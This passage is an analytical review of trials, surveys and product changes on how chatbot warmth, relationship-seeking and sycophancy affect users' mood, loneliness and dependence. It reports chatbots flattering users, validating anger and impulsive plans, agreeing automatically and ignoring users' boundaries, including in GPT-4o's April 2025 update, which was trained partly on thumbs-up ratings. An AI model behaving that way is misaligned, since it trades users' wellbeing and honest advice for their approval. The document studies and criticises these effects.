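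Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models and, like appeal, was greatest at moderate strength. Over the month, it rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster at higher strengths, while people's ratings of how well the model understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, also faster at higher strengths. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which the excitement also wears off but attachment deepens as the relationship brings benefits.

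Separation distress rose mostly in the final week. The statement referred to a weekend without the model on the first three Fridays, but on the fourth it referred to losing the model for good, along with a paid daily task. Part of the increase may therefore be a reaction to the end of the study. That reaction would not explain the 6.04-point difference between the versions, because the study ended the same way for everyone.

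In a behavioural test after the last survey, participants could either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately for the same pay, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more separation distress (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests that the question about sadness measured something real. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because the coldest version also received many goodbyes.

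The effect on future intentions is stronger evidence of wanting. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In the group that had only one session, the difference five weeks later was 1.29 points and not significant. The researchers did not track whether anyone acted on these intentions by using a companion app.

Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated AI assistants in general 11.01 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.93 points higher on actually being conscious, although most still thought AI assistants were not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on belief that they actually are conscious.

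### One extra person in 23

Average ratings can fall while average sadness rises even if no individual shows both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting separately, then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Decoupled dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% |
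| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% |

The dependency profile was more common among people who had relationship-seeking models. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must have an exposure for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

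They report one additional person with the profile for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking models had the profile, compared with 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones. There was one additional person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

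"Dependency" is a strong word for this profile, which depends on the direction of each trend regardless of its size. A person whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point would count. Nobody assessed whether these participants neglected work, sleep or friends. The profile also requires liking to fall, and liking generally fell with relationship-seeking models and rose with the others. Some of the 4.3-point difference therefore counts the same decline in liking a second time. People in this group liked the model less than they had at first, but not necessarily less than other participants liked a colder one.

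The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and got p = .025. An ordinary two-sided test would give about .05, at the edge of the usual threshold. The result justifies looking for dependency in longer trials, but it doesn't justify telling a developer that one in 23 users will become dependent.

### Better moods, unchanged mental health

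People who discussed emotional topics marked their mood on a grid just before and after each conversation. After adjustment for mood beforehand, their ratings were 2.53 points more positive with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. This benefit shrank over the month because mood after conversations fell by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 with relationship-avoiding ones, though the smaller decline was not statistically significant. At those rates, the gap would narrow by about 1.5 points over the month, so a small benefit probably remained at the end.

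The better moods did not come with better mental health. Because the questionnaires overlapped, Kirk and colleagues combined the 23 questions into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection). The difference between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations (SD) for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

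The wider of the two intervals has an upper limit of 0.10 SD, an effect that would move a person from the middle of the group past only about 4% of the others. Choosing one style over the other therefore probably made little difference to the average participant over four weeks. Some participants could still have benefited while others were harmed, and a sample of the general population includes few people in crisis.

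People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly lower emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Because topics were randomly assigned, this is reasonable evidence that the topic mattered, but it does not show whether emotional conversations worsened emotional health or policy debates improved it.

Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. Emotional health was 0.01 SD higher after a month of emotional conversations, which was not significant, and 0.09 SD higher after a month of political ones. They suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

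The figures for political conversations contain an error. The paper gives an estimate of 0.09 SD with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. An interval from this kind of regression should be centred on its estimate, but this one is centred on 0.165. The error is probably in the interval. An effect of 0.09 would put the political group 0.08 SD above the emotional group, close to the 0.06 from the randomised comparison. An effect of 0.165 would put it about 0.155 SD above, well outside the randomised interval. If the true interval is about as wide as the one for emotional conversations, it runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.15.

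Even with the right interval, this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. The two groups may have differed from the start in ways that adjusting for their earlier scores did not remove. This evidence does not justify recommending arguing about policy with a chatbot as a treatment for low mood.

### What the trial leaves open

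The main comparison is between warmer and colder steered models, and a developer is unlikely to release the colder kind. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Some of the appeal of relationship-seeking could therefore be dislike of coldness, as with the ratings of the voice assistant Robin. The peak at a strength of 0.5 shows that moderate relationship-seeking has some appeal of its own, but the 7.40-point advantage over the colder models does not measure what a developer would gain by making an ordinary chatbot warmer.

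No group went entirely without the AI. If four weeks with any of these models had improved or damaged everyone's mental health equally, comparing the versions would have shown no difference. The results therefore help show which style is better for people, but not whether people should talk to a chatbot at all.

Relationship-seeking also differs from agreeableness. An agreeable model could instead ask the user with the empty house if they want to invite a friend over. Training on pairs of warm, personal replies and cold, formal ones produces a vector that changes kindness and bonding together, so the trial cannot show how people would respond to kindness alone.

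Increasing the vector's strength also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of agreement with users rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Its scores on most other benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's across the range used in the trial. Participants with a relationship-seeking model therefore probably had one that agreed with them more, and either quality could have made them feel understood or sad to stop.

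### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Earlier in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial that varied how a chatbot spoke. In Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They did so in one of three forms:

- **Text:** ordinary ChatGPT, restricted to writing.
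- **Neutral voice:** a spoken version with a prompt that made it more professional.
- **Engaging voice:** a spoken version with a prompt that made it more emotionally expressive, in both its tone and what it said.

The researchers also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. The researchers paired every form with every kind of conversation, which made nine groups.

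Comparing the two voices is a better test of personality than comparing either with text, because text differed from both voices in more than personality. Text ChatGPT scored as the most empathetic of the three on automated classifiers.

| Measure | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Messages with an empathetic response | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
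| Messages validating the user's feelings | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

The classifiers also flagged 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of written messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that a spoken model may cut people off before they finish a thought. If so, the problem comes more from the medium than from the personality.

The study measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users with the same amount of daily use (by 0.04 with the neutral voice and 0.03 with the engaging one). They were also less dependent (by 0.07 and 0.11) and had less problematic use (by 0.03 and 0.04). People given personal topics were lonelier than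 those given open-ended ones, by 0.03, but less dependent, by 0.06. These differences are all tiny on scales that span three or four points.

Adjusting for daily use also undermines the random assignment, because the assigned form affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day is typical for someone using the engaging voice but heavy for someone using text. If lonely people talk to any chatbot longer, comparing users with equal daily use means comparing typical voice users with unusually lonely text users, so voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect. The analysis also adjusted for loneliness at the start, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

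The researchers later revised their conclusions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Many accounts of the trial still repeat the March findings about voice and personal topics, but the revised result supersedes them. It agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a model's style had no detectable effect on mental health, although this trial, with 981 people, cannot rule out small effects as firmly as theirs.

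Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes in both versions of the paper. In the March analysis, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. According to the revision, this pattern was consistent across conditions.

This is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for that. Excessive use could also cause loneliness by taking up time, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the pattern, because average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. To test whether heavier use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount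 of use at random. OpenAI's separate analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use has the same limitation.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

A trial from May 2026 varied a narrower quality than relationship-seeking. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned AI or discussed personal topics with one every other day for three weeks. The AI's three versions had the same instructions about tone and style and differed only in whether they affirmed the user's views (sycophantic), stayed neutral or questioned them (challenging). The design separated affirmation from warmth, which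 the steering vector did not.

Participants consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than to the neutral one. They also became more open to using it in place of friends. They said they would still rather turn to people close to them for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among participants with the neutral AI.

Over the three weeks, participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral versions of the AI, and the increase was faster with the sycophantic one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined. Sycophancy cannot fully explain the difference, since the feeling also increased with the neutral version. The questions may be part of the reason, because Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the model and believing that it was aware of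 one's thoughts. This combined measure could decline as the sense of connection wears off, even if the model's replies still fit what users say.

Feeling understood by the AI brought the sycophantic group no measurable benefit elsewhere. Compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people and showed no more intellectual humility. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (by 0.20 SD), although they spent as much time with others as before.

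The researchers favour the explanation that human company seems less satisfying when an AI offers nearly as much understanding with no effort. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The study did not randomise the gap itself, so something else may have both narrowed it and lowered satisfaction. The drop does not seem to come from a worse opinion of the people they had discussed. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking.

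The drop in satisfaction is compatible with the null result for social health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Their social health score combined loneliness with the number of friends and relatives a person could call on, so it could stay the same while conversations with those friends became a little less rewarding. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating, but it still gives developers who want an agreeable chatbot a reason to keep the friendly tone and leave out the automatic agreement.

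### Why trials against no chatbot cannot isolate character

Trials that compare a chatbot with nothing often report larger benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several universities in which some students used an AI wellbeing app and others did not. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among app users.

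These results support the app as a whole, but they do not show that a chatbot's personality was responsible, because the groups differed in everything the app provided. App users had a regular activity, attention to their problems and perhaps an expectation of feeling better. The app also encouraged them to take real-world steps, such as expressing gratitude to someone, which the researchers suspect helped reduce loneliness.

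Comparing an agreeable app with no app doesn't show how much the agreeableness contributed. If the agreeable app lowered loneliness by three points more than having no app, a blunt version with the same exercises might do the same, which would mean the agreeableness contributed nothing. The blunt version might instead lower loneliness by only one point, or by five if it led people to see their friends more often.

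A trial that compares only two chatbot characters can't show whether either is better or worse than no chatbot. A trial of agreeableness would therefore need at least three groups: one with an agreeable chatbot, one with the same chatbot in its ordinary character, and one with no chatbot. Both chatbots would have to offer the same exercises and equally sound advice, and the researchers would have to compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how long they chose to talk.

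## What surveys, chat logs and product changes show

People in the month-long trials used a chatbot that researchers chose for them, often for only five or ten minutes a day. In everyday life, people choose their own chatbot, and some talk to it for hours a day or keep the same companion for years. Surveys, chat logs and company usage data include these heavier users, who probably have the most to gain or lose.

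Because nobody assigned these people to their chatbots, cause and effect are hard to separate. If users of a very agreeable companion are lonelier than users of a blunt one, the companion may have isolated them, or lonely people may prefer agreeable companions. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and tested a model in which loneliness leads people to become intimate with the AI. They collected all the data at one time, so they could not rule out the reverse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions.

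Surveys also rarely measure a chatbot's personality except by asking its users. *Human 2.0?* describes research on the companion app Replika, based on Reddit posts and interviews with 21 users. One theme was that AI friends often give agreeable replies. In a follow-up survey of people who had used AI friendship apps, those who relied on them too much tended to be lonelier but also felt the relationship did more for their wellbeing. Neither part of the research compared agreeable companions with less agreeable ones.

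### Companionship on Character.AI

On Character.AI, users talk to characters that they or other users have created, including friends, romantic partners and fictional villains. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for over a month. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

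Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the participants who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so they do not necessarily show that the user felt attached to the character.

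The table shows how companionship use was related to wellbeing under each of the three definitions. The last two columns show how much that association changed with each additional standard deviation of intensity or willingness to share personal matters.

| Evidence of companionship use | Difference in wellbeing | Change with intensity | Change with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
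| User's description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | Not estimated |

Companionship is linked with lower wellbeing under all three definitions. Zhang and colleagues call the coefficients standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 indicates that wellbeing was on its original seven-point scale. People who mainly wanted companionship therefore scored about half a point lower than other users with the same intensity of use. When the researchers adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead of intensity, the difference fell to 0.22 points, so its size depends heavily on which variables the model adjusts for.

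Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, each additional SD of intensity was associated with 0.30 points more wellbeing. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, the corresponding figure was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so heavy users reported about the same wellbeing as light users. The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because heavier users in the first group reported higher wellbeing. The intensity scale also includes being proud to tell people about using chatbots, which may partly reflect a user's general confidence.

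Among companionship users, wellbeing was about 0.30 points lower per SD of disclosure. The donated chats suggest an explanation other than harm caused by the chatbot. Of the chats with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in serious trouble have more to disclose, and their wellbeing was probably low before they started using the app.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that having a small network mattered less to people who used companions, as it should if companions made up for a lack of friends. The estimate was 0.07, slightly in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.28. The coefficient for network size itself was 0.49, so the interval does not rule out a moderate effect.

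They did find that network size was less strongly linked to wellbeing among people who used chatbots intensively for any purpose, and suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the result could also mean that chatbots help isolated people most, because each SD of extra intensity went with 0.36 points more wellbeing among people with small networks (one SD below average) and only 0.14 among those with large ones. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

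### The same users a year later

Following people over time can show whether chatbot use comes before a change in wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months after their first survey. The dates, recruitment criteria and sample suggest that many of these users also took part in the earlier study, so the two studies are probably not independent.

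Most of the participants who did not return had left the recruitment platform. People with lower wellbeing and less intensive use at the start were more likely to return, and the researchers adjusted for this as far as they could. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so a year later, and also used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. The next table shows how use at each survey was related to wellbeing at the second, after adjusting for wellbeing at the first. The figures are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

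| Form of use | First survey, all 439 | First survey, 331 continuing users | Second survey, all 439 | Second survey, 331 continuing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.08* | −0.12* |
| Companionship, from descriptions | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06* | −0.08* |
| Companionship, from stated reasons | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Disclosure | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.12* |

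The links from earlier use to later wellbeing are all close to zero. However, these are direct links, which leave out any effect that early use has by leading to more use later. The total association adds that path:

total = direct + (early use → later use) × (later use → wellbeing)

For intensity, this gives −0.03 + 0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.06. Someone who started one SD above average in intensity would be expected to end the year 0.06 SD lower in wellbeing than a user of average intensity who started with the same wellbeing. Over half of this small difference comes from the link between use and wellbeing at the second survey. The researchers measured both at the same time, so lower wellbeing could have led to the heavier use.

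Zhang and colleagues propose that companions reduce wellbeing by displacing human company. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect link of about −0.02. The remaining direct link is −0.06, so reduced in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total, and about a sixth among continuing users. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between sustained use and wellbeing.

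The evidence for displacement is weaker still because the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey. A person who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot displacing any time with friends. To test displacement, researchers would need to measure human contact at least twice and check whether it fell after chatbot use rose.

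### Imagined companions

Unlike these surveys, research on emotional intelligence by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria varied the companion's character. Petrova (2026) describes it in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. The researchers first analysed online comments from chatbot users, some of whom felt better but had begun to neglect their friends. They then asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and read a scenario in which a chatbot replied either with deep empathy and emotive language or more generically.

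Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological wellbeing but weaker social connections. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically accounted for both results. In a second experiment with 350 students, both expectations were stronger when students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality.

This evidence is much weaker than the headline of Petrova's article suggests. The students predicted how they would feel, and nobody measured their mental health or friendships after they used a chatbot. Their predictions may reflect a common belief that chatbots isolate people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used relationship-seeking models did not have worse social health afterward than people who used colder ones.

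### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Companion apps attract people who want a relationship with a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to general-purpose chatbots. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, they had a language model, rather than people, read the conversations and look for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

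The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared randomly selected voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and signs of emotional engagement were generally more common among power users.

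The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups in November 2024. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, although power users were slightly more likely to. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress about them. Many voice users may never have seen the survey, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

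In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text version gave empathetic responses more often than either voice. The measures are not identical, but the contrast suggests that much of the difference in everyday use comes from who chooses voice and what they want to talk about, rather than from the voice itself.

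Phang and colleagues did not vary ChatGPT's personality, so their analysis provides little evidence about agreeableness. It does show why averages can hide problems. If an agreeable personality harmed only the people who used the chatbot most for emotional conversations, a study of typical users could miss the harm.

### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether heavy chatbot use amounts to addiction. Shen (2026) studied people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, and notes that critics see too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Shen agrees that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but warns against missing real problems.

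Part of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed research on "problematic AI use" and found that it had grown without a common framework. Some of this research compares generative AI addiction to social media addiction, while some describes feeling incomplete without access to AI.

Many dependence scales are adapted from questionnaires about social media, smartphones or the internet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that scales based on addiction symptoms may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who cannot finish work when a chatbot is down might score high on craving and withdrawal without feeling any affection for it. Making the chatbot less agreeable would not change that programmer's dependence, but it might strongly affect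 someone who misses the chatbot as a friend.

A Virginia state commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists sycophancy, human-like design and features that prolong conversations among the sources of emotional risk, but finds little scientific evidence of causal links across the population.

### When a company changes the character

Product changes can serve as natural experiments. Users do not choose when a company changes their chatbot, so a sudden shift in their feelings is probably related to the change. However, companies often change several things at once for all users, which leaves no comparison group, and the most upset users are the most likely to post about the change.

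Replika's removal of erotic role-play is an early example of a product change that distressed users. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses an analysis of Reddit posts in which users reacted with grief, anger and distress, and compares these reactions to withdrawal. The reactions also resemble ordinary grief or a customer's anger at losing a feature, and posts from one forum cannot show how common they were.

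A staggered rollout is more informative because researchers can compare people who already have a change with people still waiting for it. *Too Caring to Be Real?* (2026) used one as part of its research on AI messages that express empathy and support people's freedom to choose. This language made the AI feel more intimate, but past a certain point it also seemed less authentic. This is consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people liked moderately relationship-seeking models best.

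In the best-known change to a chatbot's character, an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 accidentally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. People who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it, so the company released it.

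That comparison test was a randomised experiment with real users, but it measured whether they liked the model. The experiments on sycophantic advice showed that how much users like a model is a poor guide to how it affects them. The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI published no data on whether it affected users' wellbeing.

A second change came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

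These reactions show that some people had become attached to a particular model, but not which of its qualities they missed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to under 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was also less warm at first, and it wrote and reasoned differently. Users who felt abandoned might have missed GPT-4o's kindness, its agreement or simply its familiar style.

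OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates how many people wanted the model, because most users no longer had access to it. Phang and colleagues cite 400 million weekly users for early 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be 400,000 people.

An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes studying such losses by distinguishing a strong bond from difficulty adapting when that bond changes. It suggests that difficulty adapting may better predict lasting distress. For example, two people might be equally fond of GPT-4o, but after losing access to it, one is sad for a weekend while the other is still missing work a month later. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established disorder.

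### Letting users choose a personality

OpenAI has also given users more control over ChatGPT's personality. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025, the company revised the list to include options such as Friendly, Professional, Candid and Efficient. The following month, it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

These settings let millions of people use the same model with different personalities, but comparing those who choose Friendly with those who choose Efficient would have the same problem as the companion surveys. If the Friendly users were lonelier, they might have chosen Friendly because they were already lonely. OpenAI could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users a starting personality and following them for several months, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

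A setting meant to change one trait may also change others. Turning up warmth, for example, may make the model agree with users more, as happened when Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking. A company offering a warmth control should therefore check the model's accuracy and sycophancy at each setting, including in long conversations with upset users.

### Agreement and conflict with the trials

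In both everyday data and the trials, heavier users tended to be more emotionally dependent, but users decided how much to talk. The reactions to losing GPT-4o also fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which some people were sad that their conversations had ended after only a month with a chatbot they had not chosen.

The findings on human contact conflict. In the Character.AI follow-up, heavier use was associated with less time spent with others in person, but in the three-week randomised trial of sycophantic AI, people with the sycophantic version saw others as much as before. The trial is better evidence about cause, but three weeks may be too short for friendships to fade.

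Findings on wellbeing conflict in a similar way. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship were clearly worse off than other users, whereas relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models left people's mental health about the same after a month. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the amount of use. At the first survey in *Living with AI Companions*, users typically spent around half an hour a day on Character.AI, several times as long as the conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

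To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who already use a companion heavily and make some of the companions, chosen at random, less agreeable. Participants would have to consent in advance and be able to get their old companion back, because the response to GPT-4o's removal suggests that some would find the change painful.
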